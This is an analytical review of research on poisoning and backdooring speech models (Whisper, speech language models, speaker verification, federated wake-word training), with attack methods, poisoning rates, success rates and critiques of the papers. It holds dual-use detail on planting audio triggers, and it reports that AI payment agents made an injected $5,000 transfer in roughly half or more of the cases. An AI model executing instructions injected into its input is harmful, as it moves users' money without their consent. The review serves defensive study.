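| Changed speaking speed | 100% |
| Emotional tone | 100% |
| Background noise | 88.7% |
| Accent | 51.1% |
| Changed volume | 4.9% |

The result for accent ranged from 34.3% on one model to 78.2% on another. Volume failed as a trigger on all three models at every poisoning rate tried, and Lin and colleagues suggest that audio encoders are insensitive to it. So a trigger that people can't hear may work much better than one they notice at once.

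### Spoken commands with false and correct labels

*Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) compares mislabelled and clean-label poisoning on the same spoken language understanding (SLU) task. The model takes a short spoken command and outputs an action, an object and a location, such as "activate", "lights" and "kitchen". The researchers trained it on Fluent Speech Commands, a set of 30,043 recordings, and without poison it got only 0.27% of these outputs wrong. They wanted the poisoned model to output "deactivate" when somebody says "activate" and a short car horn sounds.

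The attacker contributes training data, knows the model's design and training settings, and can train a surrogate model on the clean data. They lack only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

For mislabelled poisoning, the attacker needs none of this knowledge. They take recordings of "activate" commands, add the horn and change the label to "deactivate". For clean-label poisoning, they start from real "deactivate" commands and proceed as follows:

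1. Use the surrogate to work out which small changes to the waveform would make it output "activate".
2. Apply those changes in many small steps, keeping the added noise at least 30 decibels below the speech (a thousandth of its power).
3. Add the horn and leave the label as "deactivate".

A person still hears "deactivate", which matches the label. But to a model like the surrogate, the clip has the features of "activate" and a horn, so the model learns to associate the horn with the label "deactivate", almost as it would in mislabelled poisoning. Without the noise, the model would learn the label from the word and rely little on the horn.

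The noise has to fool a model the attacker has never seen, which is easier with some recordings than others. Li Xinyuan and colleagues therefore ranked the "deactivate" clips by the surrogate's loss and poisoned those with the highest loss first. A clean model already classified about 1% of the "deactivate" clips in the training set as "activate", so these needed hardly any alteration.

| Share of eligible clips poisoned | Mislabelled | Clean-label, random clips | Clean-label, hardest clips |
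|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | 80.8% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

With randomly chosen clips, clean-label poisoning needed about ten times as many poisoned clips as mislabelled poisoning. Choosing the hardest clips removed most of that difference, and in one run the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time with 1.5% poisoned. The poisoning percentages are shares of the clips eligible for poisoning, such as those labelled "deactivate", not of the whole training set, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of "the training data".

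A volunteer would find the hardest-clip attack difficult to copy. Li Xinyuan and colleagues could pick the best 1.5% from every speaker in the dataset, while a volunteer can choose only from their own recordings. A volunteer might record many versions of a command and submit the most ambiguous ones, but nobody tested that.

The 99.3% result was also lucky. Li Xinyuan and colleagues had selected it as their best attack with little poison, and when they repeated it with ten seeds, its success rate averaged 71.7% with a standard deviation of 28.3%. At least one run must have fallen below 50%, because ten results between 50% and 100% with that average could not vary so much. The noise works better on some trained models than others, and the attacker can't know in advance which one the developer will end up with. With 10% poisoned, the success rate averaged 93.5% over ten seeds, with a standard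 deviation of 4.4% and a low of 87.9%.

Single runs at low poisoning rates are weak evidence, including several in the same paper. With the easiest clips poisoned instead of the hardest, the success rate fell from 35.1% at 5% poisoned to 15.5% at 10%. With the horn at random positions, it fell from 94.7% at 10% to 6.0% at 20%. More poison shouldn't make an attack that much less effective, so chance probably explains a good deal of these swings.

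Instability matters most to a contributor, who cannot choose which training run the developer keeps and may lose a working backdoor when the developer retrains the model.

The horn also had to be fairly loud. At a 10% poisoning rate, using the hardest clips, the attack success rate was 99.8% with the horn 20 decibels below the speech and 90.5% at 30 decibels below. When the horn in the training clips was 40 decibels below the speech, the rate never exceeded 5.9%, however loud the horn was in use. But a model trained with the louder horn still responded 67.0% of the time when the horn was 40 decibels below the speech in use, so an attacker could train with a clear trigger and use a quieter one later. The attack worked best with the horn at the start of the command, probably for reasons related to the model outputting the action first.

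Noise added to fool a surrogate model can also make poisoned clips detectable, and a filter that checks for this noise stopped most of the attacks that used little poison. Xin and colleagues describe a clean-label attack that adds only a natural sound, and its success rate exceeded 90% on one keyword classifier. But it needed 1,000 poisoned clips in a ten-word dataset of about 22,000, so roughly half of the target word's recordings contained the trigger. When the sound is that common, it helps the classifier identify the word even though the word itself is clear.

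A newer attack, *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), hides the trigger better. One neural network conceals a sound inside each recording, so that the trigger differs from clip to clip. Another alters correctly labelled clips until a surrogate model's features for them match those of the triggered clips. The average attack success rate on three keyword datasets was about 88% to 90% at a poisoning rate of 0.8%, and 77% to 84% when the victim's network differed from the surrogate.

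From the paper's description, that 0.8% could be a share of all of Speech Commands (about 850 clips) or of one word's recordings (about 24). Huang and colleagues also report a single success rate for each model and dataset, with no spread across seeds, so their results may be less stable than they look.

### Everyday sounds that make Whisper write commands

The model in the last experiment could only choose from fixed lists, but Bartolini and colleagues made Whisper Tiny write whole phrases that nobody had spoken. They imagined a laboratory that wants to control a robotic vehicle by voice and downloads a dataset of spoken instructions to fine-tune Whisper. The attacker is the data contributor who published the whole dataset, including the transcripts, and made it good enough that people would want to use it.

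Seven people each read 100 instructions for the dataset, from "stop" to long requests to fetch a ball for a named robot. The researchers set aside 560 of the 700 recordings for training. They made two extra copies of each, one with industrial noise and one with the noise of an engineering lab, and added some clips of noise with an empty transcript, which brought the training set to 1,700 clips.

Poisoning Whisper required no surrogate model and no optimisation. The attack added a trigger sound to the start or end of a clip and a command to its otherwise correct transcript. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps. The commands were "Reboot", "Shut down", "Turn left", "Hey RV, stop" and "Move forward and stop". Only "Hey RV, stop" was among the recorded instructions, so Whisper had to learn new combinations of words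 for the others.

The researchers tried every pairing of trigger and command at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the training set (8 to 85 clips). They fine-tuned Whisper five times for each combination, for a total of 500 runs. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the average attack success rate reached about 90% for every trigger when it was placed before or after speech. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than 0.5%, and sometimes fell slightly.

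Command length made no clear difference. "Move forward and stop" worked about as well as "Reboot", and with the hydraulic lift it worked better. This supports the idea that a trigger mainly has to start the phrase, at least for phrases of up to four words.

One trigger, the hydraulic lift, did badly without speech around it, barely reaching 60% even at the highest poisoning rate. Bartolini and colleagues think it sounded too much like the industrial noise in the clean clips, for which Whisper had learned to write nothing. If so, a common sound is a weaker trigger when the developer already has many correctly transcribed recordings containing it. Rain or traffic might then be poor triggers in a large web collection, even though such sounds work well in small, clean datasets.

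A robot could also obey a false command because a real forklift reversed nearby. Such accidents suit an attacker who only wants disruption, and they could make the cause hard to find. But the false transcripts are easy to notice by listening to the clips. A developer who checked 50 random clips would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one poisoned clip if 5% of the clips were poisoned, but only about a 21% chance if 0.5% were. Once the model is in use, a voice detector can remove many of these triggers before they reach the model.

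### Which part of a speech language model learns the trigger?

A speech language model has more parts that could learn a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied SpeechLLM, which passes audio through an encoder, a small connector and a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Training changes the encoder's upper layers, the connector and the language model's adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

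The main attack assumes a data contributor who uploads recordings with false labels, which a developer uses to train the whole system. The trigger is a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as the speech. The researchers poisoned one task at a time, using WavLM as the encoder.

| Task | Share of training clips poisoned | Output the attacker wants | Attack success rate | Performance on clean speech, before and after |
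|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 5% | "This is a malicious sentence." | 99.2% | Word error rate 2.5% → 2.1% |
| Emotion | 8.3% | Angry | 99.3% | Accuracy 61.2% → 64.2% |
| Gender | 5% | Female | 94.4% | Accuracy 98.1% → 94.0% |
| Age | 10% | 25 | 94.2% | Average error 5.19 → 5.22 years |

With three other encoders, including Whisper's, the rate was between 90.8% and 93.9% for transcription and stayed around 99% for emotion. The amount of poisoned audio was large, though, because 5% of the roughly 360 hours of audiobooks used for transcription is about 18 hours.

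A single click was enough for emotion, gender and age, but neither one click nor three in a row affected transcription. The transcription attack worked only when the researchers repeated the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds throughout the recording. Fortier and colleagues explain that the model has to ignore everything the speaker says, so the trigger must influence every part of the audio. In Bartolini and colleagues' attack, one sound was enough, perhaps because it only added a command to an otherwise correct transcript, which seems to be easier than replacing the whole transcript. A recording full of typing is still believable, but an attacker would have to keep the noise going for as long as the victim talks.

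The researchers then kept some components clean to see where the backdoor forms. The encoder mattered most, the connector less and the language model least. The system could still learn a backdoor when its encoder had never been exposed to poisoned data, but not when the encoder and connector were both clean and frozen and only the language model's adapters learned from poisoned data. The emotion backdoor survived changes that completely stopped the transcription backdoor.

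The encoder's output suggests that the adapters failed because, in a clean model, adding the click to a recording hardly changed the encoder's vectors, so the adapters had little to respond to. In a poisoned encoder, the click changed the vectors substantially. Cosine similarity between the vectors with and without the click, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks.

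The last tests assume a different attacker, who publishes a poisoned component for others to build on. The researchers froze one part from a poisoned system and trained the rest on clean data. Only the poisoned encoder for the emotion task passed on a backdoor, with an attack success rate of 63.5%. For transcription, gender and age, the newly trained connector restored almost all of the similarity between the vectors for triggered and clean recordings. For emotion, the similarity rose only to 0.93, so part of the difference remained.

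Fortier and colleagues suspect that emotion is more vulnerable because its labels are less certain. The same recording could plausibly be labelled angry or fearful, so clean training data only weakly contradicts the backdoor, whereas a false sentence conflicts with everything in a correct transcript. This explanation fits the results, but they come from one kind of system and, for emotion, one dataset.

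Poisoned encoders may still do harm in other tasks. These backdoors formed while the whole system was learning from poisoned data and, unlike those of Yun and colleagues, were not designed to survive new training around the encoder.

### A person's voice as the trigger

All the attacks so far require adding a trigger to the recording. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the ordinary voice of one targeted person as the trigger. That person only has to speak to activate it, and the attacker needs no access to the audio.

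This attacker controls the fine-tuning of the model, as an insider or a dishonest supplier might, and has some public recordings of the target. Someone who can only contribute data could not carry out the full method, which has two phases. In the first, the attacker trains a recogniser to transcribe speech and identify speakers at the same time, using 251 audiobook readers:

L = L_transcription + 0.3 × L_speaker

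The second term penalises the encoder when a small added classifier can't tell the readers apart. Recognisers normally learn to treat different voices alike, but this phase makes the differences easier to use. The attacker then discards the added classifier.

In the second phase, the attacker trains the model to write "I am hacked" whenever the target speaks. The training data contained 20 minutes of speech in the voice of the actor Judi Dench, of which two minutes were real and 18 came from a voice-cloning model. It also included correctly transcribed clips of other speakers, to train the model to transcribe everyone else normally.

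The researchers tested the backdoor on real recordings of Dench from other occasions. Averaged over three seeds, Whisper-medium wrote the false phrase for 90.2% of them, and Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, for 97.0%. Other speakers in the same collection set off the backdoor 1.7% of the time on Whisper-medium and never on Parakeet. The cloned speech helped, since the rate on Whisper-medium was 72.6% when the researchers repeated the two real minutes instead.

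Dench turned out to be an unusually easy target. With four other actors, the attack was generally weaker and much less predictable.

| Target speaker | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% | 91.7% | 38.1% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% | 88.7% | 54.6% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% | 96.0% | 80.8% |

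Averaged over all five actors, the rates were 64.5% for Whisper-medium, 89.3% for Whisper-large and 68.9% for Parakeet. The difference was larger for a speech language model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which reached 92.4% with Dench and averaged 20.5% with the other four. Five actors are too few to show what makes a voice a good trigger.

Results again varied with the seed, with a standard deviation of 25.1% over three seeds for Patel on Whisper-medium. When the researchers limited Dench's recordings to the frequencies of a telephone line, the average on Whisper-medium fell to 53.2% with a standard deviation of 49.0%, so the backdoor must have survived almost intact in some runs and nearly disappeared in others. The average understates the danger from an attacker who controls the training, because they can keep the best of several runs.

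Voices similar to the target's sometimes trigger the backdoor. With Watts as the target, Whisper-medium wrote the false phrase for 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar speakers. Ordinary accuracy also fell. On FLEURS, a test set the attacker had not trained on, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful buyer would notice, while Parakeet's rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%. The backdoor was easier to detect in the two Qwen models, which wrote the false phrase for 19% and 26% of FLEURS clips.

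The transcript "I am hacked" would alert anyone who read it, so Krčo and colleagues tried two outputs that would be more useful to an attacker. In one, the model reversed the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a "not". This worked in 35.0% of suitable clips, but it made the recogniser much less accurate for everybody. The attacker also had to give the changed words 50 times their normal weight in the loss, which nobody can do just by contributing data.

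In the other, the model transcribed Dench correctly and then added an instruction to transfer $5,000. The researchers passed the transcripts to AI agents that could make payments in a simulated bank. An agent that receives only text can't tell that the speaker never said the last sentence, so the instruction looks like part of the user's request. Whisper-medium added the instruction to 93.2% of Dench's clips. When it did, Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time, GPT-4o 57.3%, Claude Sonnet 70.8% and Claude Opus 82.3%. Overall, about 45% to 77% of her recordings would have led to a transfer, depending on the agent. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures. GPT-4o was already more than two years old, and newer agents might behave differently. Asking the user to confirm a payment would probably stop many such transfers, as long as the confirmation doesn't go through the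 same recogniser.

The experiment closest to data poisoning alone leaves out the first phase. The attacker relabels the target's clips and fine-tunes the model on the mixture for the same total number of steps. For the fixed phrase, this worked as well on Whisper-medium as the two-phase method, with a success rate of 84.9% against 83.5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 90.2% for the two-phase method with apparently the same settings.) But it raised false activations from zero to 2.5% and the word error rate on audiobooks from 4.2% to 5.4%. For the added or removed "not", the success rate fell from 35.0% to 12.6%.

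The first phase also changed how the backdoor works. In the model trained with both phases, the difference between Dench and other speakers dominated the encoder's output, while in the model trained with one phase it was barely visible among the other variation. The researchers then took 16 clips on which only the two-phase model wrote the false phrase. When they copied one late encoder layer from that model into the one-phase model, the one-phase model wrote the phrase for 12 of them.

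Even the one-phase attacker has much more control than a contributor, because they choose the whole training mixture and repeat the target's clips 12 times. If those clips average eight seconds, they make up about 30% of the training examples. The backdoor disappeared from Whisper when Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean speech, so it mainly threatens people who use the model exactly as the attacker supplied it. A stranger could upload 20 minutes of a celebrity's real and cloned speech with false captions, but the researchers did not test whether a backdoor would form if a developer mixed those 20 minutes into thousands of hours of other people's speech.

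## Can poisoned voice recordings defeat speaker verification?

In laboratory tests, poisoned speaker-verification models have accepted an attacker's chosen sound as the voice of someone who enrolled after training ended. But several of the tested systems made many errors even without poisoned data, and most of the attackers controlled far more of the training data than one volunteer or uploader could supply.

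### A victim who is missing from the training data

Developers usually train a verification model on hundreds or thousands of people, and Alice may enrol only after that training has ended. The system then stores the average embedding of the n clips she records:

v = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Here f(x) is the embedding of clip x. To pass as Alice, a later clip has to be similar enough to v.

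An attacker can't use an ordinary backdoor to target Alice because she isn't in the training data, so there is no label "Alice" to pair with a trigger. Speaker identification doesn't have this problem, because the model chooses from a fixed list of people in its training data. In *GDBack*, for example, the attacker alters other people's clips and relabels them as the target speaker.

An attacker could try adding one trigger to every training speaker's recordings, hoping the model will match it to Alice too. But training pushes different speakers' embeddings apart, so the trigger can't easily be close to all of them. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) tried this on two models and two datasets in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*. In three of the four cases, the trigger passed as a new speaker at most 2.5% of the time. In the fourth, it passed 99.5% of the time, but only because the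 model had become much worse at telling speakers apart, with its equal error rate rising from 12.0% to 21.1%.

### One trigger for each group of voices

Zhai and colleagues' solution was to use many triggers. They computed an average embedding for each training speaker with an existing clean model, then used a standard clustering method to sort the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices. They added a quiet tone to 15% of each group's training data, using a different frequency for each group. A model trained on this data learns to place each tone near the voices in its group. If Alice sounds like the people in one group, that group's tone may be close enough to her stored embedding to pass verification.

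The attacker doesn't know which group Alice resembles, so they play all 20 tones in turn. Zhai and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the system accepted any tone. They used recordings from TIMIT, in which 630 people read ten sentences each, and from 500 speakers in VoxCeleb. They kept 10% of each dataset for testing.

| Model and dataset | Equal error rate, clean → poisoned | Attack success rate, clean → poisoned |
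|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% → 5.3% | 2.5% → 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% → 4.0% | 0% → 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% → 13.0% | 4.0% → 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% → 15.7% | 0.8% → 45.0% |

These results look weaker once the systems' normal errors are taken into account. If the clean d-vector model wrongly accepts 4.3% of strangers on TIMIT, and attempts are independent, an impostor who plays 20 different strangers' voices will get in with this probability:

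1 − (1 − 0.043)²⁰ = 58%

That is almost as good as the 63.5% from poisoning. On VoxCeleb, the same calculation gives 92%, much better than the poisoned tones' 52.0%. The comparison is rough because the threshold Zhai and colleagues used may not accept strangers at exactly the equal error rate. The tones did move close to unseen speakers, which they hardly ever did in a clean model, but an attacker wouldn't need them against systems this weak.

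Poisoning would be more useful against a stricter system. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that the US standards institute, NIST, tightened the false match rate it requires of biometrics from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker trying 20 strangers' voices would succeed about 0.2% of the time. But a stricter threshold would also reject tones that only roughly resemble Alice's voice, and Zhai and colleagues didn't test a stricter threshold.

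The most common objection to the attack is that it needs too many attempts. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate in *MASTERKEY* that playing 40 triggers of six seconds each would take four minutes. A system that locks the account after three failures would stop most of these attacks. The 63.5% success rate would fall to about 10% if exactly one of the 20 tones worked on each vulnerable person and the attacker picked three at random.

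### One trigger for everybody

An attacker who controls the training run can avoid this problem. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the attacker's own voice as the trigger, much as the Judi Dench attack on transcription used Dench's. It adds a term to the loss that trains the model to place the attacker's clips close to every training speaker. The best version succeeded 92.0% of the time on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb, counting an attack as successful if any one of several attempts passed.

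Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack with the normal loss, swapping the attacker's clips into other speakers' data. This version is closer to what a data contributor could do, and it succeeded only 10% to 36% of the time. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from control over the training run.

MasterKey needs only poisoned data and one trigger. Guo and colleagues chose a voice as close as possible to all the training speakers at once:

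e = the embedding that minimises the average of ‖e − cⱼ‖

Here cⱼ is the centre of training speaker j's clips, as computed by a surrogate model. Training doesn't have to move this voice far to bring it near any one speaker. Guo and colleagues used a voice-conversion network to produce about three seconds of ordinary-sounding speech in this voice, such as "my voice is my password". They added the clip to each training speaker's recordings under that speaker's name, where it made up 15% of the speaker's audio.

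In this scenario, the victim fine-tunes an existing model on the poisoned dataset. Guo and colleagues tested six models on 310 people who weren't in the training data, and counted a similarity above 0.75 as a success. The table shows the results for one of the two loss functions they tried.

| Model | Equal error rate, before → after poisoning | Attack success rate, before → after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
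| D-Vector | 4.8% → 5.7% | 0% → 100% |
| VGG-M | 9.4% → 8.5% | 52.2% → 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.4% → 8.7% | 4.7% → 78.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 7.8% → 6.8% | 0% → 72.4% |
| AERT | 11.3% → 7.5% | 0% → 77.8% |
| ECAPA | 5.6% → 9.6% | 64.1% → 79.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a 100% success rate at this poisoning rate, but with this loss the attack reached 100% only on D-Vector. Before poisoning, VGG-M and ECAPA already accepted the average voice as a match for more than half of the victims, so much of the attack's success on these two models is evasion rather than poisoning. This matters most at low poisoning rates. With 1% of each speaker's audio poisoned, the success rate on VGG-M was about 43%, lower than on the clean model. ResNet-50 and AERT gave better evidence that poisoning works, with success rates of around 40% at the same poisoning rate, because their clean models rarely or never accepted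 the average voice. On D-Vector, the success rate was zero at poisoning rates below 9%.

Guo and colleagues' comparison with the clustering attack is hard to interpret. They write that they reproduced that attack, but their figures for it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, are identical to those Zhai and colleagues published for VoxCeleb.

The trigger also worked when Guo and colleagues played it through a loudspeaker and recorded it on an iPhone up to a metre away, rather than feeding the file directly to the models ("over the line"). The success rate on four poisoned models was mostly above 80%. For telephone attacks, they put a degraded copy of the trigger in the training data, with added noise, coarser samples and only the frequencies from 300 to 3,400 Hz. The attacker then plays the clean version into a phone, and the call degrades it in a similar way. This preparation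 made the attack much stronger, though the paper gives the success rate as 80% in one place and an average of "over 60%" in another. Guo and colleagues had no telephone verification service to attack, so they ran the models on audio recorded at the other end of a call.

The attacker in MasterKey doesn't need to know the victim's model or voice, but must put the same clip under hundreds of people's names. In a test on another model with 921 victims, poisoning a dataset of 200 speakers compromised 245 victims, and poisoning a dataset of 400 compromised all of them. The attack failed completely against the D-Vector model when fewer than 75% of the training speakers had poisoned recordings. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could meet these conditions, but a volunteer who contributes under one name could not.

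Placing the trigger in the middle of all the voices also makes it easier to find. Guo and colleagues proposed computing the average embedding of a dataset and deleting any clip whose embedding is very close to it. In one test, this removed all 50 poisoned clips and none of the 2,500 clean ones. They didn't test the filter against an attacker who moves the trigger slightly off-centre.

### How similar must the training speaker be?

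*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* tested the clustering attack on VoxCeleb2, a much larger dataset with 5,994 training speakers. The attack failed, although the paper gives no figures. The researchers then tried the smallest possible group, which pairs one training speaker with the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

The 20 triggers were different clicking sounds, such as a pen or computer mouse click, each lasting 220 milliseconds and about as loud as the speech. For each click, the attacker chose 250 speakers, added the click to 20% of their recordings and relabelled those recordings as one target speaker. In total, this poisoned about 17% of the training set.

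The attack worked well when the model's task was to identify speakers from the training data. It succeeded 97.5% of the time with one click and one target, and averaged 75.4% with 20 clicks and 20 targets. When all 20 targets shared a single click, the average fell to 5.1%, about what random choice among them would give. The model nearly always chose one of the other 19, which illustrates why a single trigger can't easily stand for many speakers.

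For verification, the researchers looked for people in VoxCeleb1 who sounded like the target speakers in VoxCeleb2. They first reused the model from the identification test and paired each target with the most similar person available. The pairs' cosine similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then searched both datasets for the 20 most similar pairs, which scored from 0.75 to 0.98, and trained a new model with those targets. Several attacks on pairs above 0.80 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but others failed despite high similarity. The equal error rate rose only slightly, from 2.38% to 2.55%.

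Few people have such a close match. Most of the 1,211 people in VoxCeleb1 had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 to their nearest training speaker. The highest score, 0.98, is so high that the "pair" might be one celebrity who appears in both datasets, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. The attacker also has to know the victim's voice before training to find a match, and someone with recordings of the victim could clone the voice instead. Kamel and colleagues find that voice cloning requires no access to the model and that cloned voices routinely fool both machines and people.

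These results seem to conflict with MasterKey's, where one trigger worked on most unseen speakers, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. MasterKey used a whole synthetic voice as its trigger instead of a click, and the models it attacked were fine-tuned on hundreds of speakers instead of trained on thousands. Testing MasterKey on VoxCeleb2 would help explain the difference, but nobody has yet done so.

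### Poisoning the account, and a defence

An attacker can also tamper with enrolment. If half the recordings stored under Alice's name are really Mallory's, the average embedding lies somewhere between the two voices and may be close enough to Mallory's for the system to accept her as Alice. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and 50% of the enrolment data. It succeeded up to 90% of the time. Kamel and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, because it assumes ten enrolment recordings per user and real systems normally take one to three.

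*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025) proposes a defence against both this attack and one type of backdoor. The researchers gave each account ten three-second clips from LibriSpeech or VoxCeleb. In 5% of accounts, they raised the pitch of every clip and added a short high-pitched sound, the trigger from *Elements of Sound*. In another 5%, they replaced half the clips with an attacker's recordings.

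The defence has two stages. Software first measures each clip's pitch, its high-frequency energy and how much each varies, and combines these into a weighted score. It marks an account as triggered if enough clips contain suspicious high-pitched sounds, and leaves unclear cases for a person to review. A neural network then learns from embeddings of the labelled clips to classify clips as legitimate, attacked or triggered, and a vote across an account's clips decides its status.

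| Test data | Triggered accounts: attack success rate left | Attacked class: recall | Attacked class: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.2% | 95% | 76% |
| VoxCeleb | 11.1% | 94% | 68% |

Recall is the share of attacked examples that the network detected, and precision is the share of examples it labeled "attacked" that had been attacked. The first stage took four to six seconds per account. When the researchers merged the two datasets, the remaining attack success rate was 15.2%.

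The paper presents the backdoor result as a reduction from 95–100%, but that starting figure comes from *Elements of Sound*, which attacked models that recognise spoken commands. The new experiments test whether the defence labels accounts correctly, and "attack success rate" here seems to mean the share of triggered accounts it missed. The experiments also used few accounts. The VoxCeleb test had 204, and 5% of that is about ten, so 11.1% probably means the defence missed one of nine triggered accounts.

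False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where far fewer than 5% of accounts are likely to be poisoned. On LibriSpeech, the network recognised 98% of legitimate examples. If the test rates held for a bank with 100,000 accounts, 100 of them poisoned, the defence would catch about 95 and wrongly flag about 2,000 customers. The first stage is built for one kind of trigger, and the network was trained on examples of the same attacks it was tested on. The researchers didn't test the defence on clicks, on MasterKey's synthetic speech or on an attacker who knew about it.

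### What attempt limits and a second factor change

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services that check passwords to limit failed attempts. The same rule for voices would severely weaken the clustering attack but hardly affect MasterKey, which needs one attempt per account. A limit on each account also doesn't stop someone from trying once on each of thousands of accounts, the kind of campaign Guo and colleagues have in mind. A bank might catch this by checking whether the same voice is being used for different customers' accounts, since MasterKey always uses much the same voice.

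Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase would defeat tones and replayed recordings. It might not defeat MasterKey, because models poisoned with one sentence also accepted other sentences in the same synthetic voice. An attacker who could generate the requested phrase quickly enough might still pass.

A second factor, such as a password or a code sent to the customer's phone, helps against all of these attacks. If the poisoned voice check accepts the attacker 80% of the time and the attacker can obtain the code for 2% of customers, they get into 1.6% of accounts, assuming the two are independent. But the protection depends on what a caller can do with a voice match alone. In the attack Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker phones a service to change a customer's password and contact details. If a voice match is enough to change the number that receives the codes, the attacker can have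 the next code sent to their own phone.

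## What changes when the training audio stays on users' devices?

Federated learning keeps recordings on users' phones, so nobody at the company can play a suspicious clip or compare it with its transcript. That helps an attacker, but one phone among hundreds of thousands has very little influence on the model unless the attacker can magnify it.

### One round of federated averaging

Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2020), in *Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning*, describe the basic method for a wake-word model, which listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google". The server picks 400 clients and sends them the current weights. Each client trains the model on its own recordings and sends back the result. The server then averages the changes, counting clients with more recordings more heavily:

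new w = w + η × Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (wₖ − w)

Here w is a weight in the shared model, wₖ is client k's version of it after local training, nₖ is that client's number of recordings, and N is the total number of recordings in the round. The server sets η, which is 1 for a plain average. Suppose a weight is 2.0, and three phones with 10, 30 and 60 recordings return 2.4, 1.9 and 2.1. The changes are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.1, so the weighted average change is 0.04 − 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.07, and with η = 1 the new weight is 2.07. The server then sends out the new model and starts the next round.

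An attacker could gain influence just by overstating nₖ, unless the server limits it or counts every client equally.

Plain averaging works poorly when clients' data differ. Hard and colleagues simulated phones that each held one person's recordings, either all with the wake phrase or all without it. With the threshold set for about 0.2% false alarms, the averaged model missed 8.76% of wake phrases. An optimiser called Yogi, which uses the average change to choose a separate step size for each weight, cut this to 1.39%. Real systems may therefore not update the model by exactly the average, so calculations based on the averaging formula are only approximate.

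### Speech systems that have used it

An early study, *Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2018), trained a wake-word detector on crowdsourced speech. Google then used federated learning on real phones. In *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (2022), Hard, Partridge and colleagues describe what they believe was the first launch to users of a speech model trained with this method. Their best model combined federated training with ordinary training on a server and reduced estimated false activations by 19% to 23%.

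At Apple, Granqvist, Seigel and colleagues (2020) used the method for speaker verification in *Improving on-device speaker verification using federated learning with privacy*. They trained a small model on users' devices to predict characteristics of the speaker from a wake phrase, then used its predictions as extra labels when training the verification model on a server. The equal error rate fell from 10.10% to 9.50%.

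Full recognisers came later because they need so much memory. Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023), in *The Gift of Feedback*, trained part of a Google recogniser on users' corrections, and Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World*, did the same with a recogniser of about 130 million parameters. Apple's research on recognition has concentrated on privacy. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, trained a 250-million-parameter model on existing speech datasets.

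| Study | Model | Where training took place | Clients per round | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and colleagues, 2020 | Wake word | Simulation | 400 | People or a teacher model |
| Granqvist and colleagues | Speaker characteristics | Users' devices | 5,000 | Information already on the device |
| Hard and colleagues, 2022 | Wake word | Android phones | 400 | Teacher model, filtered by users' actions |
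| Zhou and colleagues | Recogniser | Users' devices | Not stated | Users' corrections |
| Xiao and colleagues | Recogniser | Phones, including Google Pixels | 128 | Users' corrections |

### Labels without people

Since nobody can listen to the recordings, the phone needs another way to label them. In the 2022 wake-word system, a teacher model trained on a server labeled each clip according to whether it contained the phrase. Hard and colleagues then discarded clips that the teacher had probably mislabeled, using signals such as whether the user seemed to repeat the phrase a few seconds later and whether a stronger model on the server had accepted the clip.

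In a test of how reliable these signals were, 117 users listened to their own clips and labeled 11,908 of them. Clips that the server's model had accepted contained the wake phrase 99% of the time. When the phone had ignored a clip and the user didn't try again, the label "no wake phrase" was correct 91% of the time. Some of the other 9% may have come from people who said the phrase and gave up. Keeping only clips that met the most reliable conditions removed 60% of the data.

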